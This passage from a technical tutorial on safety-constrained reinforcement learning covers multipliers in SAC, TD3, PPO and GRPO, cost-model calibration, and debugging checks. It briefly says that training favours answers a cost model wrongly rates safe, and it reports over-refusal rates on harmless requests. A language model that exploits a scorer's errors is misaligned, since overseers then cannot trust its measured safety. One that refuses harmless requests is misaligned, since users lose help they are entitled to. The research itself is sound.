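The conflict can become unresolvable when SAC adjusts the temperature automatically to reach a target level of randomness. A policy that takes the shortcut on a quarter of its trips has an entropy of 0.56. If the target is 0.61, the robot must take the shortcut on at least 30% of trips, which violates the safety limit. Both the temperature and the multiplier will then keep rising while safety stays below its target. The engineer should lower the entropy target, or reduce the temperature towards zero late in training.

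SAC normally adds an entropy bonus to the reward critic's training targets. The bonus must not be added to the safety critic's targets, because $q$ would then no longer represent a probability. SAC also often explores with random actions but uses the policy's average action after training. The random and average-action versions of the policy can differ in safety, so the engineer should measure both.

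None of these studies isolates the effect of entropy. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, SAC with an ordinary multiplier had a higher average cost than TD3 in some tasks and a lower one in others.

### Tests of SGPC with SAC and TD3

SGPC (safety-guiding policy constraint) adds a second safety term to SAC or TD3 learners that already use an ordinary multiplier. For each sampled state, it tries small random changes to the policy's action and looks for one with a lower predicted violation. If it finds one, an extra term in the policy loss pulls the action towards it. This term has its own multiplier, which rises whenever the search finds a correction and never falls, so the pull can return at full strength as soon as the policy becomes unsafe again.

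Liu and colleagues tested the method on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. They trained each method in five runs of one or three million steps each, then ran 100 test episodes per run. The table shows the average return and cost.

| Task | SAC, multiplier only | SAC with SGPC | TD3, multiplier only | TD3 with SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,331 / 22.1 | 2,886 / 7.0 | 2,540 / 20.0 | 2,201 / 5.0 |
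| HalfCheetah | 3,322 / 195.3 | 2,658 / 0.0 | 2,186 / 9.9 | 1,998 / 15.6 |
| Hopper | 932 / 17.1 | 1,121 / 4.0 | 1,096 / 72.9 | 827 / 0.7 |
| Walker2d | 921 / 27.1 | 2,831 / 1.5 | 2,680 / 14.1 | 2,851 / 11.7 |
| Humanoid | 5,974 / 0.5 | 6,006 / 0.0 | 6,085 / 28.6 | 5,926 / 0.8 |
| PointGoal1 | 20.6 / 21.3 | 25.6 / 12.6 | 23.5 / 24.1 | 23.3 / 9.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8 / 25.9 | 31.8 / 13.0 | 29.9 / 27.3 | 29.5 / 14.4 |
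| PointButton1 | 32.6 / 26.9 | 29.4 / 14.4 | 34.7 / 16.5 | 33.8 / 8.8 |

SGPC kept the average cost below the limit in all 16 cases, while the ordinary multiplier let it exceed the limit in seven. With SAC, SGPC also increased the return in five of eight tasks. With TD3, it increased the return only in Walker2d, so the extra safety usually came with a slightly lower return.

Some of the largest differences probably come from single failed runs. In HalfCheetah, the cost of SAC with an ordinary multiplier had a standard deviation of 389, about twice its average. This would happen if one of the five runs broke the speed limit at almost every step and the other four hardly ever did. Such a run would also explain the high average return, since the robot gets more reward for running faster.

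The average costs do not show how often an episode was safe. In PointGoal1, SAC with SGPC had an average cost of 12.6 with a standard deviation of 16.7, so some episodes must have had costs well above the average. SGPC can also be more cautious than the limit requires. With a stricter limit of 5 in the same task, SAC with SGPC had a return of 18.7 and a cost of 1.8, while TD3 with an ordinary multiplier also met the limit and had a higher return of 22.7, with a cost of 4.1.

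Ablations support the extra term, at least with SAC. In Walker2d, removing the pull towards safer actions but keeping the search for them reduced SAC's return from 2,831 to 861 and raised its cost from 1.5 to 14.0.

The number of candidate actions had a less predictable effect. In PointGoal1, SAC's return was 25.6 with 64 candidates, the setting in the main results, but between 19.5 and 20.0 with 16, 256 or 1,024. The standard deviations of about 10 in those three cases again suggest that one run out of five failed. In Hopper, the cost was 4.0 with the 16 candidates used in the main results, but 41.9 with 64, well above the limit.

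## Adding the safety term to group-relative training of language models

A language model is also a policy. The prompt is its starting state, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and a finished answer is an episode. The safety cost usually comes from a second model that scores how harmful the answer is. With PPO, an engineer can add this cost as before, with a cost critic and a multiplier. Many developers now use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) instead. GRPO has no critic and compares several answers to the same prompt. Its scoring step can cancel the multiplier, so that raising the weight on safety no longer makes the model safer.

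### Safe RLHF: PPO with a learned cost model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's comparisons between answers, then train the language model to score well on it. For *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), workers ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. *Safe RLHF* trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels.

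For a pair in which answer $y_1$ is more harmful than $y_2$, the cost model minimizes

$$-\log \text{sig}\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big) - \log \text{sig}\big(s_1 C(y_1)\big) - \log \text{sig}\big(s_2 C(y_2)\big),$$

where $\text{sig}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term only puts answers in order. The other two place the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero, without which a limit on the cost would have no meaning.

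Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but replaced this requirement with a limit on the average cost. Because the scores are unbounded, their average does not measure how often answers are harmful. If nine answers cost −5 and one costs +10, the average is −3.5, although 10% of the answers are harmful. An adjustable offset makes the limit stricter, but the limit still applies to the average cost rather than the share of harmful answers.

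The researchers trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds of PPO with a multiplier. The share of harmful answers to their own evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This fall doesn't measure the multiplier's effect alone, because each round also used new preference data and, from the second round, the researchers added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the previous model. In a more direct comparison, with GPT-4 as the judge, none of seven fixed safety weights from 0.01 to 100 balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier.

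Later work kept most of this design. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that also accept images as input. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs PPO on the reward minus the weighted cost, and takes both scores from models that Dai and colleagues' project released. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the multiplier with the exact penalty discussed earlier, on the grounds that the multiplier's guarantees hold only for an average over many policies.

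### How GRPO scores an answer

A critic for a language model is usually another large network. GRPO, which the DeepSeekMath project introduced in 2024, avoids it. For each prompt, the learner samples a group of $G$ answers, obtains their rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

All tokens of answer $i$ share the advantage $A_i$. The rest of the update is PPO's clipped objective, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model.

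The two operations in this formula have different effects. Subtracting the group mean rescales the expected gradient but keeps its direction. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that it is equivalent to subtracting the average score of the other answers, which is a valid baseline, and multiplying the result by $(G-1)/G$.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. If an answer is either right or wrong and the model is right with probability $p$, GRPO with large groups maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$. Its slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%, so prompts with rare successes or rare failures get more weight. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as a step size that adapts to each prompt. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division.

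### Two places to add the cost

An engineer can subtract the cost before the normalization or after it. With combined rewards, the learner forms $S_i = R_i - \lambda C_i$ and standardizes the result:

$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \bar S}{\sigma_S}.$$

With combined advantages, it standardizes reward and cost separately and then subtracts:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R} - \lambda\,\frac{C_i - \bar C}{\sigma_C}.$$

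For example, a group of four answers might have rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 and costs 0, 0, 0 and 1, so that the most useful answer is also the only harmful one. The standard deviation is 1.118 for the rewards and 0.433 for the costs. With $\lambda = 2$, the combined rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 2, with standard deviation 0.707. If we rewrite the first formula in terms of the standardized reward, the weight on that reward is $\sigma_R/\sigma_S$. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 therefore increases this weight from 1 to 1.58, although the engineer meant to change only the weight on safety.

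| $\lambda$ | $\sigma_S$ | Weight on standardized reward | Harmful answer's advantage, combined rewards | Harmful answer's advantage, combined advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | 1.00 | +1.34 | +1.34 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.35 | +0.90 | −0.39 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.58 | 0 | −2.12 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 1.00 | −1.34 | −5.59 |
| 10 | 3.54 | 0.32 | −1.70 | −15.98 |

As the multiplier increases, the shared denominator first shrinks, because the cost cancels part of the variation in reward, and then grows as the cost dominates. With combined rewards, the harmful answer's advantage cannot fall below −1.73, no matter how large the multiplier is.

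### Does the shared denominator change the direction?

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* and recommend combined advantages rather than combined rewards. They argue that with combined rewards, changing one multiplier also changes the relative weights of the reward and the other constraints, so the update is "altered both in magnitude and in direction".

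Their own formula does not support the part about direction. Let $\psi_i$ be the summed scores of answer $i$. Before any clipping, the update from one group with combined rewards is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_S}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \big[(R_i-\bar R) - \lambda\,(C_i - \bar C)\big]\,\psi_i.$$

Everything after the first fraction is an ordinary estimate of the Lagrangian gradient, and $\sigma_S$ is a single positive number. Changing $\lambda$ changes the update's direction exactly as the Lagrangian requires. In the table, the weights on reward and cost change together, so one unit of cost still offsets $\lambda$ units of reward. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) likewise observes that in GRPO with several rewards, the denominator is one scale for the whole group and preserves the relative weights.

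The distortion appears when the learner averages over groups, because each group is divided by its own standard deviation. Suppose a second group has the same rewards but no harmful answer, so its standard deviation is 1.118 for every $\lambda$. The first group then counts 1.58 times as much as the second at $\lambda = 2$, but only 0.32 times as much at $\lambda = 10$. Raising $\lambda$ from 4 to 10 lowers the weight on each unit of cost in the first group from 3.58 to 2.83, while the weight on reward in the second group stays the same. The direction of the whole batch can therefore differ from the Lagrangian direction, even though each group's direction is correct.

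In the extreme case, only one of the two signals varies within a group, and the weight on that signal cancels. For example, if every answer has the same reward, a safety multiplier of 0.01 has the same effect as a multiplier of 10.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) demonstrated this cancellation in training, though not with a safety term. Agents did household tasks in a text simulation and received a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Early on, many groups contained only failures, so the extra reward supplied most of the variation in reward. With each of the coefficients 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were about 7 to 9, and the success rate fell to 1% or less. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought performance back to the level of agents trained without the extra reward.

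### Constrained GRPO in a gridworld, in driving and in arithmetic

Constrained GRPO, by Girgis and colleagues, uses combined advantages. Each cost is 0 or 1, so each limit is a permitted rate of violations. The weights on reward and costs always add up to 1. With a single cost, this amounts to dividing both terms by $1+\lambda$.

The first test was a 10 × 10 grid in which an agent had to reach a goal. A fifth of the squares were lava, and the agent occasionally had to stop to recharge its battery. The limits were 1% each for stepping on lava and for having a low battery. Over five runs, training was more stable with combined advantages, and the agent used the permitted violations to reach the goal more often. Combined rewards pushed both violation rates to almost zero early in training, although the multipliers were small. In a separate test with fixed weights, a weight of only 0.01 on lava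 had nearly the full effect.

Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the changing effective weights, but the cancellation is a simpler explanation. The agent receives a reward only at the goal. In many early groups, none of the eight episodes receives a reward, so the costs alone determine the update at any weight above zero.

In the second test, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters planned a car's path on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded driving scenes. The main reward covered progress and comfort. Three constraints required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area, and drive in the correct direction, each at least 99% of the time. Stage 1 uses real scenes, and stage 2 uses synthetic scenes in which the car starts from a slightly wrong position. Any scene with a violation gets an overall score of zero. Each cell shows the stage 1 result, then the stage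 2 result.

| Method | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.986 / 0.895 | 0.891 / 0.812 | 0.721 / 0.767 | 0.737 / 0.536 |
| GRPO, combined rewards | 0.955 / 0.810 | 0.887 / 0.784 | 0.868 / 0.939 | 0.743 / 0.436 |
| GRPO, combined advantages | 0.957 / 0.853 | 0.928 / 0.830 | 0.796 / 0.863 | 0.774 / 0.516 |

Combining advantages worked better than combining rewards in both stages. In stage 2, combining rewards scored slightly worse than the model before reinforcement learning (0.444). PPO-Lagrangian avoided more collisions in both stages and had the best overall score in stage 2, but it made slower progress and needed a second 3-billion-parameter model as the critic. No method reached 99% on avoiding collisions or on staying within the drivable area, and the results don't include a measure of variation between runs.

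The training curves show the opposite fault from the one in the gridworld. With combined rewards, the weight on the main reward fell almost to zero, yet the car kept making more progress and still left the drivable area too often. Cancellation can cause this too, because whenever all 16 plans for a scene have the same constraint results, the model trains on progress at full strength for that scene, however small the weight on progress.

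The third test was GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The main reward was for short answers, and the constraints were on correctness, format and whether the answer was a whole number. The table shows the share of correct answers and the average length in tokens. GDPO, described below, also normalizes each signal separately but has no multiplier.

| Method | 1.5B parameters | 3B parameters | 7B parameters |
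|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% / 347 | 64.2% / 753 | 89.1% / 328 |
| GDPO | 62.9% / 297 | 77.0% / 330 | 76.8% / 127 |
| GRPO, combined rewards | 64.0% / 247 | 75.1% / 335 | 73.1% / 120 |
| GRPO, combined advantages | 71.2% / 293 | 80.2% / 350 | 88.7% / 257 |

Combining advantages instead of rewards raised the share of correct answers by 5 to 16 percentage points, but also made answers longer. PPO-Lagrangian did poorly with the two smaller models but was slightly more accurate with the largest. The models met the required correctness rates of 75%, 90% and 95% on the training problems, according to Girgis and colleagues, but none met them on the test problems.

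### What lambda means after separate normalization

Separate normalization removes the shared denominator but changes the meaning of $\lambda$, as FSRL's separate rescaling does with PPO. In the four-answer example, the penalty for a violation in units of reward is $\lambda\,\sigma_R/\sigma_C$, or 5.2 instead of 2. The penalty also differs between prompts. In a group of 16 answers, the standard deviation of the cost is 0.24 if one answer is harmful and 0.5 if eight are. If rewards vary equally in the two groups, the penalty for a violation is about twice as large in the first as in the second.

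An adjustable multiplier can compensate for the overall size of the penalty on violations, but not for how the penalty differs between prompts. The learner still weights safety more heavily on prompts where violations are already rare, so it may give up more reward than necessary for the same overall violation rate. A multiplier tuned under one normalization is also useless as a starting value for another.

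A group gives no safety signal under either scheme if all of its answers violate the constraint or none do. If each answer violates it independently with probability $p$, Bay and Yearick's formula gives the probability of such a group as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $G$ is the group size. At a violation rate of 1%, this is 92% for groups of 8, 85% for groups of 16 and 53% for groups of 64. These percentages are higher if the rate varies between prompts but still averages 1%.

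Silent groups do not bias the gradient estimate if the learner subtracts only the mean, because occasional mixed groups make the estimate correct on average. However, silent groups leave the estimate noisy and provide no safety gradient on prompts that the model always answers harmfully. These prompts still count towards the measured violation rate, so they can keep raising the multiplier, and the extra safety weight then affects only the other prompts.

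Some GRPO variants discard groups whose rewards are all equal. When a safety term is added, the code should keep a group if either its rewards or its costs vary. Otherwise it may discard the rare groups that provide the safety signal.

### GDPO

*MO-GRPO* (2025) normalizes several objectives separately, without constraints. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does the same, then standardizes the summed advantages over the whole batch. This last step scales all groups by the same factor, so it limits the size of the update without changing the balance between groups.

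Their main argument is that combining rewards loses information. If two answers are each scored by two rewards of 0 or 1, the totals (0, 1) and (0, 2) give identical advantages, although the second pair differs more. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to continuous scores and proves that answers with the same total always get the same advantage. In a constrained problem, however, such answers should tie, because the Lagrangian is itself a weighted total. The stronger reason to normalize rewards separately is that this stops a weight from cancelling in groups where only one signal varies.

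In a tool-calling test with five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached 32.8% average accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy but 0% correct formatting. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the correctness reward may have outweighed the format reward. A multiplier could in principle correct this difference in scale, but these experiments used fixed weights.

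Liu, Dong and colleagues also found that fixed weights do not reliably set priorities. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, because length was much easier to learn than correctness. This supports stating a limit and measuring whether the model meets it.

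CorrGRPO is another option, though nobody seems to have tried it with a multiplier. It divides the combined reward by the square root of the sum of all correlations between its parts. For one reward and one cost with correlation $\rho$, the denominator is $\sqrt{2-2\rho}$, which does not depend on $\lambda$. In the four-answer example, it is 0.67 for every positive multiplier. Each group would therefore keep its Lagrangian direction, and the weight on cost would grow in proportion to $\lambda$.

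### Limits on harmful answers with GRPO

Several methods from 2026 use GRPO to train language models under constraints. *HIPO* (Chen, Luo et al., 2026) requires a model to follow the developer's instructions even when a user's request conflicts with them. A larger language model scores compliance and usefulness in separate calls, and the learner uses the combined advantages. In SAFETY-GRPO, from *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026), the reward consists only of the weighted costs, so with a single constraint the usual group normalization would cancel the multiplier.

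*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of normalizations for harmfulness. Han trained a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model with two limits: at most 10% harmful answers to harmful requests, and at most 10% refusals of harmless ones. On a harmful request, the reward is $1-p$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer gives harmful help. The safety term changes this reward to $1-(1+\lambda)p$, but dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the factor $1+\lambda$.

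The table shows the share of harmful answers to 1,037 test prompts, averaged over three runs. "Calibrated" means Han corrected the scores used for the penalty and the multiplier, as explained below.

| Advantage | No limits | Limits, raw scores | Limits, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined rewards, standardized by group | 8.9% | not tested | 10.2% |
| Combined rewards, mean subtracted only | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
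| Combined advantages | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

With group-standardized combined rewards, the multiplier for harm rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing harm. Both alternatives, mean subtraction and combined advantages, reduced harm once the scores were accurate. Combined advantages had the lowest final harm rate, but also started from a lower rate. The limits reduced the harm rate by 7.0 percentage points with mean subtraction and 4.1 with combined advantages, and the model trained with mean subtraction stayed closer to the original. These results show that the multiplier must affect the gradient, but they don't establish which alternative is better.

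On 100 harmless test requests that look risky, the safer model, trained with calibrated combined advantages, refused 4.0%, compared with 1.3% for standard GRPO. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests cut its harmful answers to 5.0%, almost as low as the safer model's rate, but it then refused 25% of the harmless requests.

### The gradient is only as good as the cost model

The score-function identity gives the gradient of the average score that the cost model assigns. If those scores are wrong, more samples or a better learner won't fix the error, because the gradient is still that of the assigned scores rather than the true cost.

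Cost models make many mistakes. In Dai and colleagues' three rounds, the cost model ranked 74% to 76% of test pairs correctly and classified 85% to 96% of answers correctly as safe or unsafe. The unified version, which was used for the scores in *Robust General Utility*, ranked 70% of pairs and classified 86% of answers correctly. Suppose a classifier is 86% accurate on both safe and unsafe answers, and 2% of a model's answers are harmful. It would flag about 15% of the answers, most of them wrongly. If the harmful rate were measured by these flags, a 5% limit would be out of reach, and the multiplier would keep growing even though the model's true rate was already below the limit.

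As with off-policy cost critics, scores that rank answers correctly can still lead to the wrong multiplier if their average is wrong. Han shows that if the average is too high by $b$ and the multiplier settles between its bounds, the true rate is $\varepsilon - b$ instead of the intended limit $\varepsilon$. The multiplier rises to its maximum if no policy can achieve that rate, and falls to zero if the policy's rate is already lower.

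Han tested this by distorting one scorer's probabilities without changing their order. Cubing them, which turns 0.5 into 0.125, switched the constraint off and left 12.2% of test answers harmful. Raising them to the power 0.3, which turns 0.5 into 0.81, drove both multipliers to their maximum of 10. Both results appeared in all three runs.

An undistorted scorer caused a similar problem when it estimated a refusal rate of 18% on harmless requests, although the labelled rate was 2%. The multiplier for refusals therefore rose to between 1.5 and 3.0 and pushed the model to refuse less, which worked against the limit on harm. Han corrected the scores with an increasing function fitted to labelled training answers. About 200 labels per question reduced the average error to roughly 0.01. The correction should be applied only to the penalty and the multiplier update. When Han also applied it to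 the basic reward, many different answers received the same score, and harm rose from 5.7% to 7.0% in one comparison.

The errors also change as the policy learns. Early in one of Han's runs, the scorer underestimated the rate of harm by 24 percentage points, although its average error over the whole run was 2 points. A correction based on the initial model's answers could be wrong later, which is why Han used answers from throughout a training run. Training also favours answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe, just as an off-policy learner favours actions whose cost its critic underestimates. Dai and colleagues limited this problem by training new cost models on fresh answers in each round.

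Separate normalization also magnifies small random errors in the scores of equally safe answers, just as FSRL's rescaling magnifies critic errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports this effect for learned reward models. Removing the division by the standard deviation improved results when scores were noisy and close together, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and accurate.

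Calibration can only match the scores to the judgments of whoever provides the labels. Han used a larger language model to label the answers, then had one person label 200 of them without seeing the model's labels. After the sample was weighted to represent all answers, the model had flagged 72% of those the person considered harmful, and the person considered 19% of the flagged answers acceptable.

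## Checking the modified algorithm and the trained policy

A faulty safety term rarely stops a program from running. The reward still rises and the multiplier still changes, so training can look normal while the policy follows the wrong gradient. This section starts with the quickest checks, which need no training.

### Comparing the gradient with a known answer

The engineer first needs a problem small enough to solve exactly, such as the 20-step example. Its safety probability has a formula, so the engineer can evaluate it at $\theta + 0.01$ and $\theta - 0.01$ and divide the difference by 0.02. This finite difference gives a gradient of −0.132. The learner's code, run on a few thousand episodes with a fixed policy, should produce a gradient estimate that matches this value within the estimate's standard error.

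The two probabilities should come from the formula because simulation is too noisy. Even with a wider step of 0.1 in each direction, getting a standard error of 10% would take about 43,000 episodes on each side.

If the values disagree, their ratio helps locate the fault. A ratio of −1 means a sign error. A ratio near zero suggests that the critic's output doesn't depend on the action. A ratio of 1/20 means that the code averages over steps where the formula sums. Averaging is harmless if the reward gradient is scaled by the same factor, because it then changes only the step size. If only one of the gradients is scaled, the multiplier is effectively wrong by a factor of 20, so the engineer should check the reward gradient in the same way.

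In the 20-step example, the risky action does harm immediately, so the example can't reveal every fault. A second version, in which the harm comes ten steps after the action, tests whether the cost critic, with its discount, still attributes the harm to that action.

A slightly larger test is to train the whole learner on problems that the model can already solve, where a sound learner should reach nearly 100% reward. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) did this with a language model and 1,460 mathematics problems, and standard PPO with a critic collapsed. One fault they found was that the critic's output had no bounds. The rewards were 0 or 1, but the critic predicted values outside that range, which destabilized training. A safety critic that predicts the probability of staying safe should therefore have its output bounded between 0 and 1.

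The equivalent test for safety uses a large multiplier and a few tasks that the robot can certainly do safely. If the share of safe episodes stalls well below 100%, the problem is in the training, not the difficulty of the tasks.

### Setting the multiplier to zero, then very high

The modified learner should behave like the original when the multiplier is set to zero and its updates are switched off. If both programs start from the same random seed, their policy weights should be identical after the first update. A mismatch can be harmless, for example when the cost critic draws extra random numbers or the safe-so-far flag adds an input to the network. In those cases, the engineer has to compare learning curves over several seeds. A mismatch is harmful if the cost critic shares layers with the policy, because training the critic then changes the policy even when the multiplier is zero.

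Published results can fail a similar check. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safe learning methods on simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. In the easiest version of Humanoid Height, where a humanoid must move forward under a low ceiling, plain PPO had an average cost of 20.2. PPO-Lagrangian also stayed within the limit throughout training. Its multiplier starts at zero and should have stayed there, so the two learners should have been equivalent. Yet PPO's reward was 5,230 and PPO-Lagrangian's was only 2,793.

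The gap may arise because the multiplier update in CRAX uses the limit per step, which is 25/1,000 = 0.025 in this task, rather than the limit per episode. A humanoid that falls after 200 steps with a total cost of 10 is well within the episode limit of 25, but its cost per step is 0.05, so the multiplier would rise. Short episodes are common early in training, when the humanoid keeps falling.

A related check is to keep the multiplier high but set every cost to zero. This should also reproduce the original learner, apart from any overall scaling of the update. If it doesn't, the code is probably rescaling the cost critic's errors so that they act as a training signal.

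Next, the engineer fixes the multiplier at a series of increasing values and trains briefly with each. Violations should fall until the policy is as safe as it can be. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of six tasks built on the computer game Doom, includes such a sweep for PPO with a fixed penalty. In all six tasks, the cost fell with every increase in the penalty weight. The table shows two of the tasks.

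| Weight on cost | Remedy Rush: return | Remedy Rush: cost | Precipice Plunge: return | Precipice Plunge: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 50.5 | 609.7 | 408.4 |
| 0.5 | 57.0 | 23.1 | 441.6 | 399.1 |
| 1 | 18.3 | 6.0 | 196.9 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.03 | 203.5 | 1.2 |

In Precipice Plunge, where the agent climbs down a cave and fall damage counts as cost, the results jump from one extreme to the other, much as they do in the fork. In Remedy Rush, the safest policy earns no reward, so a low cost at a high multiplier confirms that the safety term works but doesn't show that the policy is useful. If the cost rises with the weight, the sign is wrong. If the cost doesn't respond, either the weight cancels out somewhere or the cost never reaches the policy update.

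The same sweep can set an upper bound for an adjustable multiplier. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the last tested value before the return falls to 75% or less of what it was with a multiplier of zero. The bound was 1 in a simple grid task, 10 in CarGoal and 30 in PointGoal, so a bound from one task may not suit another.

### Signs, units, discounting and episode ends

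The easiest way to check the remaining details is with a short episode written by hand. For example, it might have ten steps, no reward, and a violation at step 6. The engineer works out every cost, advantage and multiplier change on paper, runs the episode through the code and compares the results. After one policy update, the action that led to the violation should be less likely.

Units matter most for the multiplier's learning rate. PPO-Lagrangian in CRAX uses a rate of 3 with costs measured per step. If a policy exceeds its cost limit by 10 over a 1,000-step episode, the excess per step is 0.01 and the multiplier rises by 0.03. With episode totals, the same rate would raise the multiplier by 30.

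The engineer checks the discount by moving the violation from step 6 to step 9. The measured cost should stay the same if the limit applies to an undiscounted total. Another version of the test should split the episode between two batches. The learner in CRAX collects eight steps at a time from each of 2,048 parallel simulations, so a 1,000-step episode spans 125 segments. The safe-so-far flag must carry over from one segment to the next, or a robot that has already failed will count as safe again.

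Episodes can end in three ways, and each needs its own test:

- The robot falls or crashes, and the episode is over. No future cost follows.
- The episode reaches the last step that the safety requirement covers. No future cost follows here either, and the critic needs the remaining time as an input.
- The simulator stops for convenience, although the real task would continue. The critic's prediction for the next state then has to stand in for the missing future.

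If the code treats the third case like the second, training leaves out any danger after the cut-off, so a robot could learn to head for a wall at full speed just before the simulator stops. If the code treats the first case like the third, the critic keeps predicting costs for a robot that can no longer act.

### What to record during training

Plotting the multiplier and the observed violation rate on the same graph helps reveal delay. If both rise and fall regularly and the multiplier peaks after the violation rate, that is a sign that the multiplier is responding late.

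The engineer should also record the lengths of the reward gradient and the weighted safety gradient, and the angle between them. At a solution where the safety limit restricts the reward, the two gradients have equal lengths and opposite directions, so the angle should approach 180° and a wide angle is not in itself a fault. At the fork, the angle is 180° for every policy. It is more worrying if violations continue while the weighted safety gradient stays much shorter than the reward gradient, because the reward then dominates every update.

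Noise makes the angle between the reward and safety gradients hard to interpret. If the safety gradients from two halves of a batch have a cosine of only 0.04 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.2 with the true safety gradient. Even if reward and safety were exactly opposed and the reward gradient were exact, the measured angle would be about 102°, which suggests little conflict. Recording how well the two halves agree therefore helps in interpreting the angle. The reward gradient should come from one half and the safety gradient from the other, because estimates from the same episodes share noise.

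The critic's predicted violation rate should match the rate observed in new episodes. Its fit to its training targets is a poor substitute for this comparison. In Qi and colleagues' test, the targets contained the critic's own earlier predictions, so the critic soon explained nearly all the variation in them even though training remained unstable.

Finally, the engineer should count the batches that contain no safety signal. If 2% of episodes contain a violation and each batch has 50 episodes, about 36% of batches will contain no violation. A much larger share means that the code is losing some of the safety costs.

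If training happens on a real robot, violations during training do harm too. Tomilin and colleagues measure them as the average excess over the cost limit during training. They tracked four constrained methods in Humanoid Velocity, where a simulated humanoid must run without breaking a speed limit. All four ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training. One of these, P3O, had an average excess greater than the cost limit.

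### What the evidence on conflicting gradients shows

In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) counted conflicts between gradients while training simulated robots. Their method, GCR-PPO, trains a critic with a separate output for each part of the reward and computes a PPO gradient for each part. Two gradients conflict if the angle between them exceeds 90°. When the gradient of a regularizer, such as a penalty on motor torque, conflicts with a task gradient, GCR-PPO removes the part that opposes the task.

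The comparison of GCR-PPO with PPO covers 13 standard tasks, with ten runs each. The table shows six of these tasks, ordered by the average number of conflicting pairs.

| Task | Conflicting pairs | PPO reward | GCR-PPO reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 0.15 | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| Turning a cube, Shadow hand | 0.39 | 9,453 | 9,231 |
| Ant | 2.49 | 195.1 | 197.5 |
| Humanoid | 3.13 | 276.6 | 329.8 |
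| Turning a cube, Allegro hand | 4.55 | 167.7 | 174.8 |
| Digit, walking while handling objects | 30.71 | 23.5 | 33.1 |

GCR-PPO got more reward in 10 of the 13 tasks, and the gain tended to grow with the number of conflicts (rank correlation 0.74). The gain averaged 4.6% across all tasks, but only about 0.6% across the 11 tasks other than Humanoid and Digit. Part of it came from the separate critic outputs, which raised the average by 2.1% without any treatment of conflicts. Recording conflicts is therefore useful for finding the few tasks where they matter, and most tasks may need no remedy.

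GCR-PPO puts the task ahead of regularizers, so classing safety as a regularizer would be dangerous. The method would weaken the safety gradient whenever that gradient opposed the task gradient. At the fork, where the two are exactly opposed, it would remove the safety gradient completely. A safety version has to reverse the order of priority and adjust the reward gradient instead, as the projection methods described earlier do.

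Munn and colleagues' normalization is easier to reuse. It centres each advantage but divides all of them by the same number, the standard deviation of their sum:

$$\hat A_k = \frac{A_k - \text{mean}(A_k)}{\text{std}\big(\sum_j A_j\big)}.$$

With one reward and one cost, the parts are $A_{\text{rew}}$ and $-\lambda A_{\text{cost}}$. Suppose their advantages have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 before weighting, and $\lambda$ is 20. The weighted cost then varies one fifth as much as the reward, and the shared divisor preserves that ratio. If the code standardized each advantage separately and then applied the multiplier, the cost would vary 20 times as much as the reward, so the ratio would be 100 times larger. Munn and colleagues did not test the normalization on its own, so the argument for it is algebraic.

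A shared divisor can amplify noise when the true advantages are small, as Qi and colleagues point out, and so can FSRL's separate rescaling. Subtracting the batch average can also turn a small positive advantage negative. In a small test by Qi and colleagues, removing the normalization left the training reward about the same and improved results on separate problems.

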